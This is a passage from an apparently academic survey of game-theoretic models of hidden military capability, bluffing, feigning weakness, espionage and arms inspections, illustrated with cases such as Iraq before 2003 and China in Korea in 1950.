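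Now suppose the other state is publicly known to have become better at hassling. The limits rise to 0.825 for a good hassler and 0.65 for a poor one. The rising state would average 0.17 by staying within the lower limit and 0.24 by going to the higher one, so it invests 0.825, and there is war one time in five. The other state's greater skill at limited strikes has made its threat to invade less of a deterrent. In Schram's account, Saddam made this kind of gamble and lost.

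The argument explains why a ruler might knowingly risk a war he was sure to lose, but it is hard to confirm. Schram concedes that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if America had been worse at air strikes. As a prisoner, Saddam had reasons to lie to his interrogator, although the recorded conversations support his account. To fit the case to the model, Schram must also treat keeping inspectors out as an investment in future strength, when it mostly preserved the strength Iraq already had. The evidence that Iraqi leaders expected air strikes is as consistent with a misjudgement of American intentions as with a calculated gamble.

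Benson and Wen doubt that Iraq is a clear case of deterrence by doubt. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Saddam seems to have cooperated with inspectors to some extent while trying to keep them uncertain. They suggest that he did this because he thought the United States was more likely to attack if he refused inspections altogether. If so, he took the danger of an American attack more seriously than his later remarks to Piro imply.

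Baliga and Sjöström's model has a single watching state, but Saddam, as Lake argued, was addressing more than one audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) analyses a state with two potential attackers. One, like Iran in Saddam's case, is tempted by the state's weakness, and the other, like the United States, by the chance to stop it from becoming strong. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium in this model too, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

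Baliga and Sjöström mention a type of rival whose position resembles that of the United States, though they leave it out of their main analysis. This "tough dove" would not attack a state it knew to be unarmed, but it would attack an armed one even without special reason to think it dangerous. An unarmed state can only lose by leaving such a rival in doubt. Iraq could not prove to Washington that it was unarmed without also proving it to Tehran, because inspectors' findings are public.

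## Pretending to be weak and pretending to be strong

Iraq left its rivals in doubt, but a state can also try to convince a rival of something false or hide a fact from it. A weak state may bluff by acting strong to get a better offer. A strong state may feign weakness so that its enemy is unprepared if war comes. A state of any strength may hide what its forces can do so that rivals can't find a counter. A rival's silence about its strength may therefore indicate weakness, strength or neither.

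### Bluffing

Bluffing, the kind of misrepresentation Fearon described, works only where strong states have no easy way to prove their strength. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives an example of such proof from the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already beaten off one attack and ignored earlier claims that resistance was hopeless. He now said that if the enemy was so strong, he should be allowed to see for himself. A Confederate general led him along the lines and let him count the guns, and Wilder surrendered.

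If the Confederates had been bluffing, they would have had to refuse. Bluffing is easier when rivals judge by appearances. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas in plain view, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, but the American technology was far better.

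### Why a strong state might act weak

Massing troops on a border shows that a government is serious, but it also gives the enemy a reason to bring up reinforcements. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models a state facing this trade-off. The arming state knows whether it is weak or strong and makes one demand. The other state accepts or goes to war, and it can pay to mobilise more forces before fighting.

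The numbers in this example are illustrative. War reduces each state's payoff by 0.05, mobilising reduces the watching state's payoff by another 0.1, and the arming state is equally likely to be weak or strong. The table gives the arming state's chance of victory.

| | Watching state does not mobilise | Watching state mobilises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arming state is strong | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Arming state is weak | 0.3 | 0.25 |

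The watching state benefits from mobilising only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival is strong. In one equilibrium, a weak arming state always demands 0.47 of the prize. A strong one demands 0.75 three-quarters of the time and copies the weak state's demand the rest of the time. The watching state knows that only a strong state demands 0.75, so it mobilises whenever it refuses that demand. It refuses 83 per cent of the time. It refuses the smaller demand 30 per cent of the time (other rates would also fit) and then fights without mobilising.

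A strong state does equally well by demanding 0.75 or 0.47. Demanding 0.75 occasionally brings a very good settlement but usually leads to war with a prepared enemy, worth 0.55. Demanding 0.47 usually brings a poor settlement but sometimes leads to war with an unprepared enemy, which is worth 0.85, so a strong state that makes this demand hopes the other side will refuse it.

This changes if war is more damaging. If war did 0.1 of damage to each state, the smaller demand would rise to 0.52, which is better for a strong state than fighting a prepared enemy. The watching state could then always accept that demand, and a strong state that pretended to be weak would settle for a moderate deal rather than launch a surprise attack.

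If *p* is the chance that the arming state is strong and *q* the suspicion at which the watching state starts to mobilise, a strong state feigns weakness with probability

(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p*(1 − *q*)).

When strong states are rarer, each of them feigns weakness more often. If *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the probability of feigning would rise from 25 to 58 per cent. Slantchev's commentary on the formula has this the wrong way round. A larger benefit from surprise makes feigning less common, because the watching state has more to lose from being fooled and so mobilises on a weaker suspicion. If it would lose 95 per cent of the time when unprepared, instead of 90, it would mobilise once it saw a 17 per cent chance that its opponent was strong, and the probability of feigning would fall from 25 to 20 per cent.

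The model also has equilibria in which each type of state makes a different demand, and others in which weak states bluff. Slantchev gives reasons to think that feigning weakness is more plausible than either when it is possible, but the model doesn't show how often real states do it.

Slantchev also analyses a version in which each state chooses how hard to fight. Suppose two states are equally able to sustain a war, so that each would win half the time if both knew it. If the watching state thinks its rival has only a one-in-five chance of being this strong and will otherwise hardly resist, it makes little effort. Each state then expects to win 83 per cent of the time. The arming state is right, because it has encouraged the optimism that keeps its enemy's effort low. Since it encouraged that optimism, it learns nothing from its enemy's confidence, and neither state revises its view until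 they fight.

Slantchev concludes that public debate can hurt democratic leaders in bargaining because it makes it hard for them to feign weakness. In his model, a leader who cannot hide his resolve gets worse terms when he is unwilling to fight, and runs a higher risk of war for the same terms when he is willing. Many scholars think instead that democratic leaders bargain well because public debate makes it hard for them to bluff, which makes their threats believable. Slantchev's conclusion follows only if rivals expect less open governments to feign weakness some of the time.

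### China in 1950

Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, after UN forces under American command had routed the North Korean army, the United States had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify Korea. China issued warnings, partly through a diplomatic channel it knew the Americans distrusted. At one point it said South Korean troops could cross as long as American troops did not.

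Washington looked for signs that the warnings were serious and found few. China had not mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. It had also not intervened just after the American landing at Inchon, when doing so would have made the most military sense. In late November the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops, but China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They had marched along mountain roads and hidden by day, and officers could shoot any man who moved while aircraft were overhead. General MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November that was meant to get his troops home by Christmas, and the Chinese decisively defeated it.

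The economist Thomas Schelling found China's secret entry into the Korean War hard to explain, because a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN forces to stop. Slantchev answers that American air power could have destroyed the Chinese army if China had revealed it, and that a warning might have led the United States to send more forces. China's offer to let South Korean troops cross the 38th parallel resembles the small demand in the model, because it asked for less than China wanted and suggested that China would not fight hard.

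The case strongly supports part of the argument, since China clearly gave up a chance to deter the United States in return for surprise. It is less clear that China hid its strength as a bargaining tactic. Slantchev concedes that by the time Mao decided to intervene, China may have been unable to deter the Americans without open Soviet support. If Mao thought so too, he had nothing left to bargain for, and the military advantage is enough to explain the secrecy. Slantchev rejects other scholars' arguments that the Chinese threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, or that China's leaders wanted to fight.

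### Secrets that a state could prove for nothing

If the strong state in Slantchev's model could prove its strength for free, it would show its forces, demand 0.75 and get it. Lindsey points out that free, credible proof removes the risk of war from this model and from Meirowitz and Sartori's. He then describes a situation in which states would keep their secrets, and sometimes fight, even if they could offer such proof.

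Whether a state pretends to be weak or strong depends on what it is hiding. Extra troops help a state whatever its enemy does. A plan to attack from an unexpected direction helps mainly because the enemy is defending somewhere else, so revealing the plan destroys much of its value. In Lindsey's model, both sides know the overall balance of forces, but only the arming state knows how good its less obvious plan of attack is.

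Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the arming state can attack by a familiar or an unfamiliar route, and the watching state can guard only one. War lowers each state's payoff by 0.1. A strong arming state wins by the unfamiliar route 80 per cent of the time if it is unguarded and 40 per cent if it is guarded. A weak one does better by the familiar route, winning 40 per cent of the time if it is unguarded and 20 per cent if it is guarded. Either type can prove its capabilities for free, and the two states then settle and share the gains from avoiding war equally. This gives a strong state a payoff of 0.4 and a weak one 0.2.

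Suppose the watching state guards each route half the time. A strong state that keeps its secret and attacks wins 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.5 after the cost of war, so it prefers this to proving its strength. A weak state that attacks wins 30 per cent of the time. That is worth 0.2, the same as admitting its weakness, so it is willing to attack some of the time.

This equilibrium requires some weak states to attack. If only strong states attacked, the watching state would always guard the unfamiliar route, and a strong state would do better to disclose its plan and settle. The watching state is willing to divide its attention only if two-thirds of attackers are weak. If 5 per cent of all arming states are strong, the chance of war is therefore 15 per cent, and most wars are with states that had no good secret plan. In those wars the watching state prepares for a threat that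 does not exist, which Lindsey calls false pessimism. This raises a weak attacker's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent.

The watching state could prevent all of these wars by offering slightly more than 0.25. A weak state would accept, so an attack would no longer leave the watching state uncertain, and a strong state would then disclose its plan. But the watching state would be offering more than necessary to the 95 per cent of states that are weak. It would make the offer only if it thought that more than about 7 per cent of states were strong. If war cost each side more than about 0.13, every state would disclose its plans, and there would be no war.

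Lindsey illustrates the danger of underestimating a rival with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraqi and American planners broadly agreed that a direct assault on Kuwait would cause about 10,000 American casualties, more than the White House would accept. The Americans planned instead to go around through the western desert, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. They could easily have shown that this was possible, since it depended largely on satellite navigation and most of their receivers were commercial models. But Iraq would then have moved its troops. Iraq had put its best forces in Kuwait, with more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches, and lost quickly.

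The evidence shows that disclosure would have had little downside, but not that American leaders weighed a better offer from Iraq against the loss of surprise. Lindsey's example of the atomic bomb is closer to such a choice. In 1945 American officials considered demonstrating the bomb to make Japan surrender. They rejected the idea partly because Japan could have moved prisoners of war near likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers.

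His example of overestimating a rival is the French attack on Minorca in 1756. Britain believed France was about to invade across the Channel, and France kept up fake preparations there, although it had no troop transports in the Channel ports. Britain brought 8,000 Hessian soldiers to England and left Minorca poorly defended. France took the island, and Britain declared war as soon as it heard of the invasion. The two countries were already fighting in North America, so the case is better evidence of how a war spread than of how one began.

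Lindsey's argument applies to most surprise attacks. He cites a survey of 63 attempts between 1914 and 1968, in which nearly three-quarters concerned the place or direction of the attack rather than the intention to attack. The argument also applies to investment that is useful only for a particular plan. The mobile harbours that the Allies secretly developed before 1944 made it practical to land in Normandy, where there was no deep-water port. If Germany had known about them, it would have had a strong reason to move its defences.

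### Disclosure in peacetime

Most of the time there is no crisis, and a government can benefit for years from a reputation for strength. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states therefore disclose more in long peacetime competitions than earlier work suggested. States are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival can develop countermeasures.

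*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives Cold War examples of hiding a capability and of revealing one. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. Revealing this ability carried less risk because it was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures.

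Green and Long also describe a middle course, in which a state reveals what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that it had stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, and apparently fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Part of this account relies on the claims of a former planner of the deception. The CIA's finding also does not prove that the false details caused the Soviet failure to counter the aircraft.

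Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that disclosing a new weapon can waste a rival's money, because a rival that only partly understands the weapon may spend heavily on defences against it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, lists three reasons to disclose in a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. But Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, warn that every disclosure carries some risk that others will copy the technology. Total secrecy also carries a military risk, since, as Holmes points out, forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

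### Reading a rival's silence

A government trying to interpret a rival's behaviour can ask what the rival expects to happen next, how easily others could counter the rival if it disclosed more, and how much the rival values a settlement.

| | What the rival expects next | How easily disclosure could be countered | What a settlement is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluffing strength | an offer | there is little to counter | more than war |
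| Feigning weakness | a last round of bargaining, then perhaps war | easily, if there is time to mobilise | less than war with an unprepared enemy |
| Hiding a capability | war, or years of competition | cheaply, by moving defences or fixing a flaw | less than the secret is worth in war |

If the rival wants a settlement and could prove its strength without helping anyone counter it, its silence is good evidence of weakness. Wilder was right to expect a strong army to show its strength.

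If disclosure would help the watching state mobilise, a modest demand or a lack of preparations is much weaker evidence that a rival is weak. In the example from Slantchev's model, the small demand leads the watching state to lower its estimate of the chance that the rival is strong from 50 to 20 per cent, just low enough for it not to mobilise. In 1950 American officials were reassured by the absence of visible troop movements, which China had most reason to hide.

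If a rival's advantage depends on secrecy, its silence is little guide to its strength but may be a warning of war. In the example from Lindsey's model, states that do not intend to fight settle or disclose, and only attackers keep their plans secret. A third of attackers are strong, although only one state in twenty is strong to begin with. Stalin later said that the German attack of 1941 had surprised him because "Hitler made no demands on Russia". Lindsey advises leaders not to count on receiving such demands before an attack.

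Green and Long would expect a state to stay silent in peacetime about a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter, so silence is no evidence that the capability does not exist. Secrecy need not be aimed at a rival either. Joseph and Poznansky argue in *Secret Innovation* (2024) that it helps research teams in national security agencies get risky projects through early testing, so an agency may hide a project to protect it from its own government.

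## Whether spying and inspections calm or inflame the rivalry

Governments spy on their rivals, and sometimes negotiate inspections, to find out what weapons they have built. Better information can reduce the risk of war while leaving the rival with more weapons. It can also give a government a reason to attack. The effect depends largely on who gets the information, when, and whether the other side knows.

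### A spy in the arming example

In the worked example of secret arming, one state could spend 0.1 to raise its chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.6, and the watching state then offered it either 0.5 or 0.2 of the prize. Suppose the watching state has a spy who discovers new arms half the time and never reports arms that do not exist, and both states know this.

If the spy finds arms, the watching state offers 0.5 and there is no war. If the spy finds nothing, the rival may still be armed. Finding nothing would lower the chance that the rival had armed to 43 per cent if it kept arming 60 per cent of the time. The watching state would then always make the low offer, and secret arming would be the rival's better choice. So the rival arms more often, until at 75 per cent a report of nothing leaves the watching state as unsure as it was without a spy. Out of 100 such rivals, 25 are unarmed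 and 75 are armed. The spy misses half of the armed ones, or 37.5, which is 60 per cent of the 62.5 rivals on whom it finds nothing.

After such a report, the watching state still makes the low offer a third of the time. War breaks out when the other state has armed, the spy has missed it and the offer is low. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 12.5 per cent.

| | No spy | Spy the rival knows about | Spy the rival does not suspect |
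| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the state arms | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Probability of war | 20% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Average spending on arms | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| Average losses from war, both sides | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Total waste | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Watching state's average payoff | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The spy prevents wars by revealing armed rivals in time for a better offer. But an unarmed rival gains from looking as if it might be armed only if many of the rivals the spy has not exposed are armed. A better spy therefore leads to more arming and fewer wars. If the spy detects arms 90 per cent of the time, the rival arms 94 per cent of the time and the chance of war is 3 per cent. With a perfect spy, the rival would always arm and there would never be a war.

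Spying calms this rivalry only if the rival expects it. Even then, the spy is worth nothing to the watching state, even if the spy works for free, because the rival's extra arming cancels the benefit. An unsuspected spy is worth 0.06 but makes war more likely. A report of no arms is then reassuring, so the watching state always makes the low offer, and every armed rival the spy missed refuses it.

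### Paying for the spy

Governments choose whether to spy, and their rivals usually cannot see the choice. Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, analyse two players who fix their plans before play begins, one of whom can buy unreliable information about the other's plan. They find that in nearly all games where each player has two options, the price affects whether the player buys information but not which information it buys, and that a player who buys information acts on it as if it were certain.

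The arming example gives a similar result. Suppose the spy costs 0.02 and the watching state hires the spy in secret. In equilibrium, it hires the spy a third of the time and otherwise makes the generous offer without looking. The rival arms 70 per cent of the time, and the chance of war is 12 per cent. When the spy finds nothing, there is still a 54 per cent chance that the rival has armed, but the watching state always makes the low offer. If it had planned to make the generous offer whatever the spy reported, it would not have hired the spy.

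A higher fee for spying makes the arming state arm slightly less but does not change how often the watching state spies, until the fee reaches 0.06. Above that, the watching state stops spying and the chance of war jumps from 10 to 20 per cent. Expensive espionage is therefore worse for peace than cheap espionage in this example, although total waste is 0.10 at every fee.

### Finding a weakness

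A spy might instead look for proof that the rival has not armed. Suppose the spy finds that proof half the time when it exists. An unarmed state would receive 0.2 if exposed and at most 0.5 otherwise, for an average of at most 0.35. Arming brings 0.4, so the state always arms, the watching state always offers 0.5, and there is no war. The state spends more on arms than it did without spying because it fears being exposed as unarmed.

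Peace survives because the watching state can exploit an unarmed rival by offering it less instead of attacking. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the watching state can only attack or refrain, so an opportunistic state attacks when it has proof that its rival is weak.

Some discoveries also lose their value as soon as the rival suspects them. Suppose the rival has not armed, and the watching state expects to keep 0.8 by offering 0.2. Its spy then finds a gap in the rival's air defences. Until the rival closes it, the gap raises the watching state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.95, so war is now worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the watching state. The watching state would accept a settlement that gave it 0.9, and so would the rival if it knew about the gap. But a sudden demand for 0.9 would alert the rival, which would close the gap and refuse. The watching state therefore attacks, because war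 is worth more to it than the 0.8 it expected to keep.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model this temptation over time. A spy that listens to a target can act boldly on what it hears and reveal itself, or do nothing. Doing nothing makes the target less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes bold action more attractive to the spy. A long period without signs of espionage is thus poor evidence that nobody is listening. Bils and colleagues also point out that the possibility of spies can lead a target to obscure its plans. That would protect it from attack but also remove some of the information that prevents wars in the arming example.

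### When the answer to a warning is a strike

In the arming example, a false report of arms would lead the watching state to offer 0.5 to a rival that would have accepted 0.2. If the watching state responds to warnings with air strikes, a false report starts a conflict. In an unpublished 2009 paper, Dov Biran and Yair Tauman modeled a potential bomb builder that faces an enemy with imperfect intelligence and has no way to prove its innocence. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) extends that model by letting a state without a bomb open its facilities.

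In the model, the arming state decides in secret whether to build a bomb. It can refuse inspection, in which case the watching state gets an intelligence report that is correct with a known probability, whether or not there is a bomb. The watching state then decides whether to attack, and an attack always destroys the bomb if there is one. The states cannot bargain. In the numerical example, the arming state values keeping a bomb at 1, peace without a bomb at 0.15, being attacked when it has no bomb at 0.1, and losing a bomb at 0. The watching state values peace without a bomb at 1, destroying a bomb at 0.7, attacking when there is no bomb at 0.2, and letting a bomb survive at 0.

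The table applies their formulas to these values, with reports of different accuracy. Their own example uses 80 per cent.

| Accuracy of the report | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States refusing inspection that are building a bomb | 63% | 82% | 11% |
| Chance of attack after a report of a bomb | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Chance of attack after a report of no bomb | 73% | 38% | 0 |
| Overall chance of attack on a state refusing inspection | 87% | 81% | 18% |
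| Highest cost at which an unarmed state would open its facilities | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Between 60 and 80 per cent, better intelligence leads to more building and fewer attacks, for the same reason as in the arming example. A report of no bomb is more reassuring when it comes from a better source, so the watching state will remain willing to attack after such a report only if more states build. The article's introduction states that worse intelligence never makes building less likely, but its formulas show that it does over this range.

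When accuracy passes about 86 per cent, the risk of discovery deters most building, and the watching state stops attacking after a report of no bomb. So few states then build that almost half of all reports of a bomb are false, and the watching state sometimes ignores them. The preventive war model has a similar sudden drop once the detection probability is high enough.

Below that threshold, the watching state sometimes attacks a state that has built nothing, even when its intelligence correctly reports this. In the example with 80 per cent accuracy, it attacks 37.5 per cent of the unarmed, uninspected states that its intelligence has cleared. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that this was arguably Saddam Hussein's situation in 2003. But American intelligence reported that Iraq did have forbidden weapons, so the case fits the model's false alarms better.

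More accurate intelligence also benefits the arming state, whose payoff from refusing inspection rises from 0.125 to 0.145 as accuracy improves from 80 to 90 per cent. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a government might want to leak information to the enemy's spies. But good intelligence also weakens a state's reason to admit inspectors. At 80 per cent accuracy, an unarmed state that would lose 0.015 by opening its facilities still does so, and avoids attack. At 90 per cent it does better to refuse and rely on the enemy's spies to find that it is unarmed, although they will sometimes be wrong.

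### Jamming the spy

*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a state that may be building a bomb and another state that spies on it. Only the spying state knows how accurate its intelligence is. A state that is building a bomb wants to disrupt that intelligence, and can use a technology that sometimes makes the spies' report no better than a coin toss. A state that is not building one doesn't interfere, because it wants the report to be correct.

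They find that better jamming hurts the state that has it. Suppose, to simplify their model, that both states know accuracy is 90 per cent, that the payoffs are those in the table, and that jamming works one time in five. The watching state can no longer trust a report of no bomb, so it attacks after a quarter of such reports. The share of uninspected states that build rises from 11 to 85 per cent and the chance of attack from 18 to 79 per cent, while the arming state's payoff falls from 0.145 to 0.133. The effect is large because this much jamming pushes accuracy back below the threshold, whereas jamming that worked one time in ten would change almost nothing.

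The arming state would gain by promising not to jam, but it would break the promise once it had decided to build. Without a credible promise, it has more reason to open its facilities. In the example, a state that would lose 0.015 by opening refuses inspection when jamming is impossible and accepts it when jamming is possible.

In this model, the watching state follows its intelligence if it knows the source is good enough and otherwise ignores it, never acting at random. An arming state that overestimates the watching state's poor intelligence service may benefit from the mistake, because it builds less often and the watching state expects this and holds back.

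Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, consider instead a watching state that does not know whether its rival can jam its surveillance at all. A state that can jam does better than one that cannot, so no state would give up the ability. But the more the watching state suspects jamming, the more aggressively it behaves, which can leave every state worse off, including those that cannot jam.

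### When the arming state does the spying

The arming state may also want to know what its rival will tolerate. In Schram's model of limited strikes, the rising state invests 0.825, gambling that its rival will tolerate that much, but a fifth of the time the rival's true limit is 0.65 and war follows. A spy who reported the true limit would prevent that war, because the rising state would invest only 0.65 in those cases. Average investment would fall from 0.825 to 0.79.

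Where the rising state invested only 0.625 to be safe, the same spy would raise its average investment to 0.665, and there would be no war with or without the spy. Schram makes the related point that uncertainty over a state's response can hold a rival back, so a state that becomes easier to predict may lose this advantage.

Solan and Yariv show when the target of such spying may gain from it. Their example is a chain store that threatens a price war against any new competitor. The threat is not credible, because once a competitor enters, the chain would do better to share the market. But if the chain must set its policy in advance, a competitor that can spy on the policy has reason to take a real commitment seriously. They find that espionage occurs in such games if and only if letting the target publicly commit first would change the outcome. In a 1998 version of the paper, they found that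 cheap espionage leads some chains to fight and others to share the market.

The watching state in the arming example would also gain by committing to an offer. If it had to fix its offer before the rival chose whether to arm, and the rival's spies could observe that offer perfectly, the state would offer 0.41, the rival would not arm, and there would be no war. Governments can seldom commit so firmly, and a leaked plan would not reassure the rival if the cabinet could soon change it.

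### Inspections by agreement

States can also agree to monitor each other's arms. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that such agreements are uncommon because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, and what it reveals may help an enemy attack. In their model, everyone already knows that a state without a deal is arming. The state still refuses monitoring because openness would weaken it in a war, and the other state would then offer less or attack.

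The illustrative numbers from the preventive war example also show when a deal can hold in a rivalry without a fixed end. War is again worth 0.5 per period to the watching state. It is worth 0.3 to the arming state, or 0.6 once that state has new weapons. A programme now costs 0.05 per period and has a 5 per cent chance of success in each. Without a deal, the arming state pursues the programme and the watching state tolerates it, because tolerating it is worth about 0.67 per period, more than war. Both states could gain from a deal that saved the cost of the programme.

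Coe and Vaynman's conditions imply that inspectors are unnecessary if the watching state has at least a 24 per cent chance per period of noticing an unfinished programme by its own means. The arming state then has too much to lose by cheating. If the programme's chance of success were 10 per cent per period instead of 5, the watching state would need a 92 per cent chance of noticing, because cheating would succeed much sooner.

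If the watching state cannot detect cheating well enough on its own, the arming state has to admit inspectors. They must be able to catch cheating without revealing too much about the arming state's defences. The arming state could always expel them and start building, which is worth about 0.31 per period, so a deal must give it at least that much. The watching state must get at least what it would gain by attacking a rival whose defences it has just inspected. Both shares must fit within the prize, so the deal survives only if that attack is worth no more than 0.69 per period. Attacking a rival it has not inspected is worth 0.5, so inspectors can reveal quite a lot before the agreement collapses. If they reveal too much, no terms will work, however reliably they detect cheating.

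The condition does not measure how much a particular inspection regime would help an attacker, and a government deciding whether to admit inspectors can only guess. But the condition implies that inspections are more likely to work when they can check for forbidden weapons without revealing ordinary defences.

Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would expose his conventional forces to Iran fits the argument well. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors while under threat of American attack fits it too, though a state hiding a weapons programme would also refuse.

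### What openness costs at home

Accepting inspections can weaken a government politically as well as militarily. Jelnov and colleagues assume that some governments would rather be attacked than lose the standing that opening their facilities would take from them. They place Saddam in this group, because admitting that he had no forbidden weapons would have weakened him inside Iraq and in the Arab world. They contrast him with Iran's leaders, who accepted inspections in 2015 when continued sanctions threatened unrest. The domestic harm from openness therefore depends partly on the pressure a government would face if it stayed closed. Jelnov and colleagues add that before 2015 outsiders could not tell what Iran's leaders preferred.

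In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), a state without a bomb may even refuse inspections to provoke an attack that would win it support at home and abroad. This possibility would give the watching state still more reason to doubt that a refusal is a sign of a bomb.

Governments also differ in how much they must tell their own citizens about defence, which Iwanami and Okazawa (2025) discuss in *Political responsiveness and transparency in defense policymaking*. A parliament that debates the defence budget in public gives rivals some of the information they would otherwise need spies to get. In the arming example, that would lead the government to arm more often and fight less often, with no change in total waste. If the debate also revealed weaknesses, the government would have even more reason to arm.

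The table gives the effect of each kind of information in the examples.

| Information | Who gets it | Decision that follows | Arming | War |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all secret arms, through a spy both states know about | watching state | final offer | rises from 60% to 75% | falls from 20% to 12.5% |
| The same, through a spy the rival does not suspect | watching state | final offer | stays at 60% | rises from 20% to 30% |
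| Proof, half the time, that an unarmed rival is unarmed | watching state | final offer | rises from 60% to 100% | falls from 20% to 0 |
| A temporary gap in an unarmed rival's defences | watching state | whether to attack | no change, if unexpected | rises |
| Reports on a bomb programme, 80% accurate instead of 60% | watching state | whether to attack | rises from 63% to 82% | falls from 87% to 81% |
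| The same reports, 90% accurate instead of 80% | watching state | whether to attack | falls from 82% to 11% | falls from 81% to 18% |
| How much investment the rival will tolerate | arming state | how much to invest | rises or falls slightly | falls from 20% to 0, or stays at 0 |
| Whether a state is keeping to an arms deal | watching state | whether to continue the deal | stops, if the deal holds | none, if the deal holds |

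## What the evidence says about uncertainty and war

In the models, hidden arming leads to war only because it leaves a rival unsure who is stronger. Evidence that uncertainty from any source leads to war therefore supports part of the theory. Evidence about hidden arming itself is much scarcer because researchers can't easily measure what governments hid from one another. Most have relied on visible conditions that should accompany uncertainty, such as an even balance of forces or the arrival of a new weapon.

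### Statistical studies of disputes

In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) used a final-offer model and statistics on past conflicts to argue that states know least about each other when they are about equally powerful, and that this uncertainty makes conflict more likely.

The same percentage increase in hidden forces matters more when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose a state's chance of victory is its share of the two sides' total forces, and it has secretly added a fifth to its own. If each side appears to have 100 units, the hidden forces raise the state's chance from 50 to 55 per cent. If the state appears to have 10 units against 100, they raise its chance only from 9 to 11 per cent.

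Reed's finding counts against the old view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty makes evenly matched states more likely to fight. Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one, and its explanation doesn't depend on hidden information. Measures of visible power would also miss a secret build-up. In *Information and Economic Interdependence*, Reed (2003) similarly argued that trading states fight less because they bargain with a clearer idea of what the other will accept.

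By contrast, *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) describes a study in which greater uncertainty about how a war would turn out was associated with less conflict. The researchers divided the world into five regions, counted neighbours and major powers as possible participants, and compared their measure of uncertainty with the start of militarised disputes.

The two findings can both be right, because two governments can be very unsure who would win and still agree on the odds. They then have no reason to disagree about a fair settlement, and if they dislike gambling, an unpredictable war makes them more willing to compromise. In the bargaining model, the danger comes from one government knowing something that the other does not. A measure of how unpredictable wars are doesn't capture that difference in knowledge.

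In *Are You Certain?*, Schub measured how sure leaders sounded in more than 850 speaker texts from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises involving the United States. He found that greater certainty can make war more likely when the officials in charge of diplomacy are not involved in the estimates, or when leaders have no combat experience.

Schub's result is consistent with the bargaining model, because a government can be certain and wrong. In the earlier final-offer example, suppose that 60 per cent of rivals are tough. A stronger state that knows this offers 0.4 and avoids war. If it is instead sure that its rival is weak, it offers 0.2 and fights 60 per cent of the time. The result does count against the assumption, shared by most of the models, that governments judge the odds without bias.

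Better measures of capability would help. *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel 2020) estimates states' nuclear proficiency as a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly and must be inferred from several imperfect indicators. Earlier measures treated every indicator as equally informative and ignored measurement error. An estimate with a margin of error could show roughly how unsure an outsider should be about a country's capability, but not how unsure a particular rival was, since that rival might have had spies.

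None of these studies observes hidden investment. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, argue that research offers little guidance on where uncertainty about military power comes from, and look for what makes governments' assessments more or less accurate. Bas and Coe's comparison of nuclear programmes with intelligence estimates comes closer to a test, because governments tried to hide their investment in these programmes, but it covers only one kind of weapon and few countries.

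### Gunpowder after Constantinople

Tchaouchev (2025), in *Learning When to Fight: Technological Diffusion and Frequency of Conflict in Medieval Europe*, studies a moment when uncertainty fell, to avoid having to measure secrets. By the 1440s European gunsmiths could make cannon that broke castle walls, but commanders disagreed about how useful they were. The writer Christine de Pizan had estimated that taking a well-defended place required 248 cannon, about as many as the whole kingdom of France had in the 1450s.

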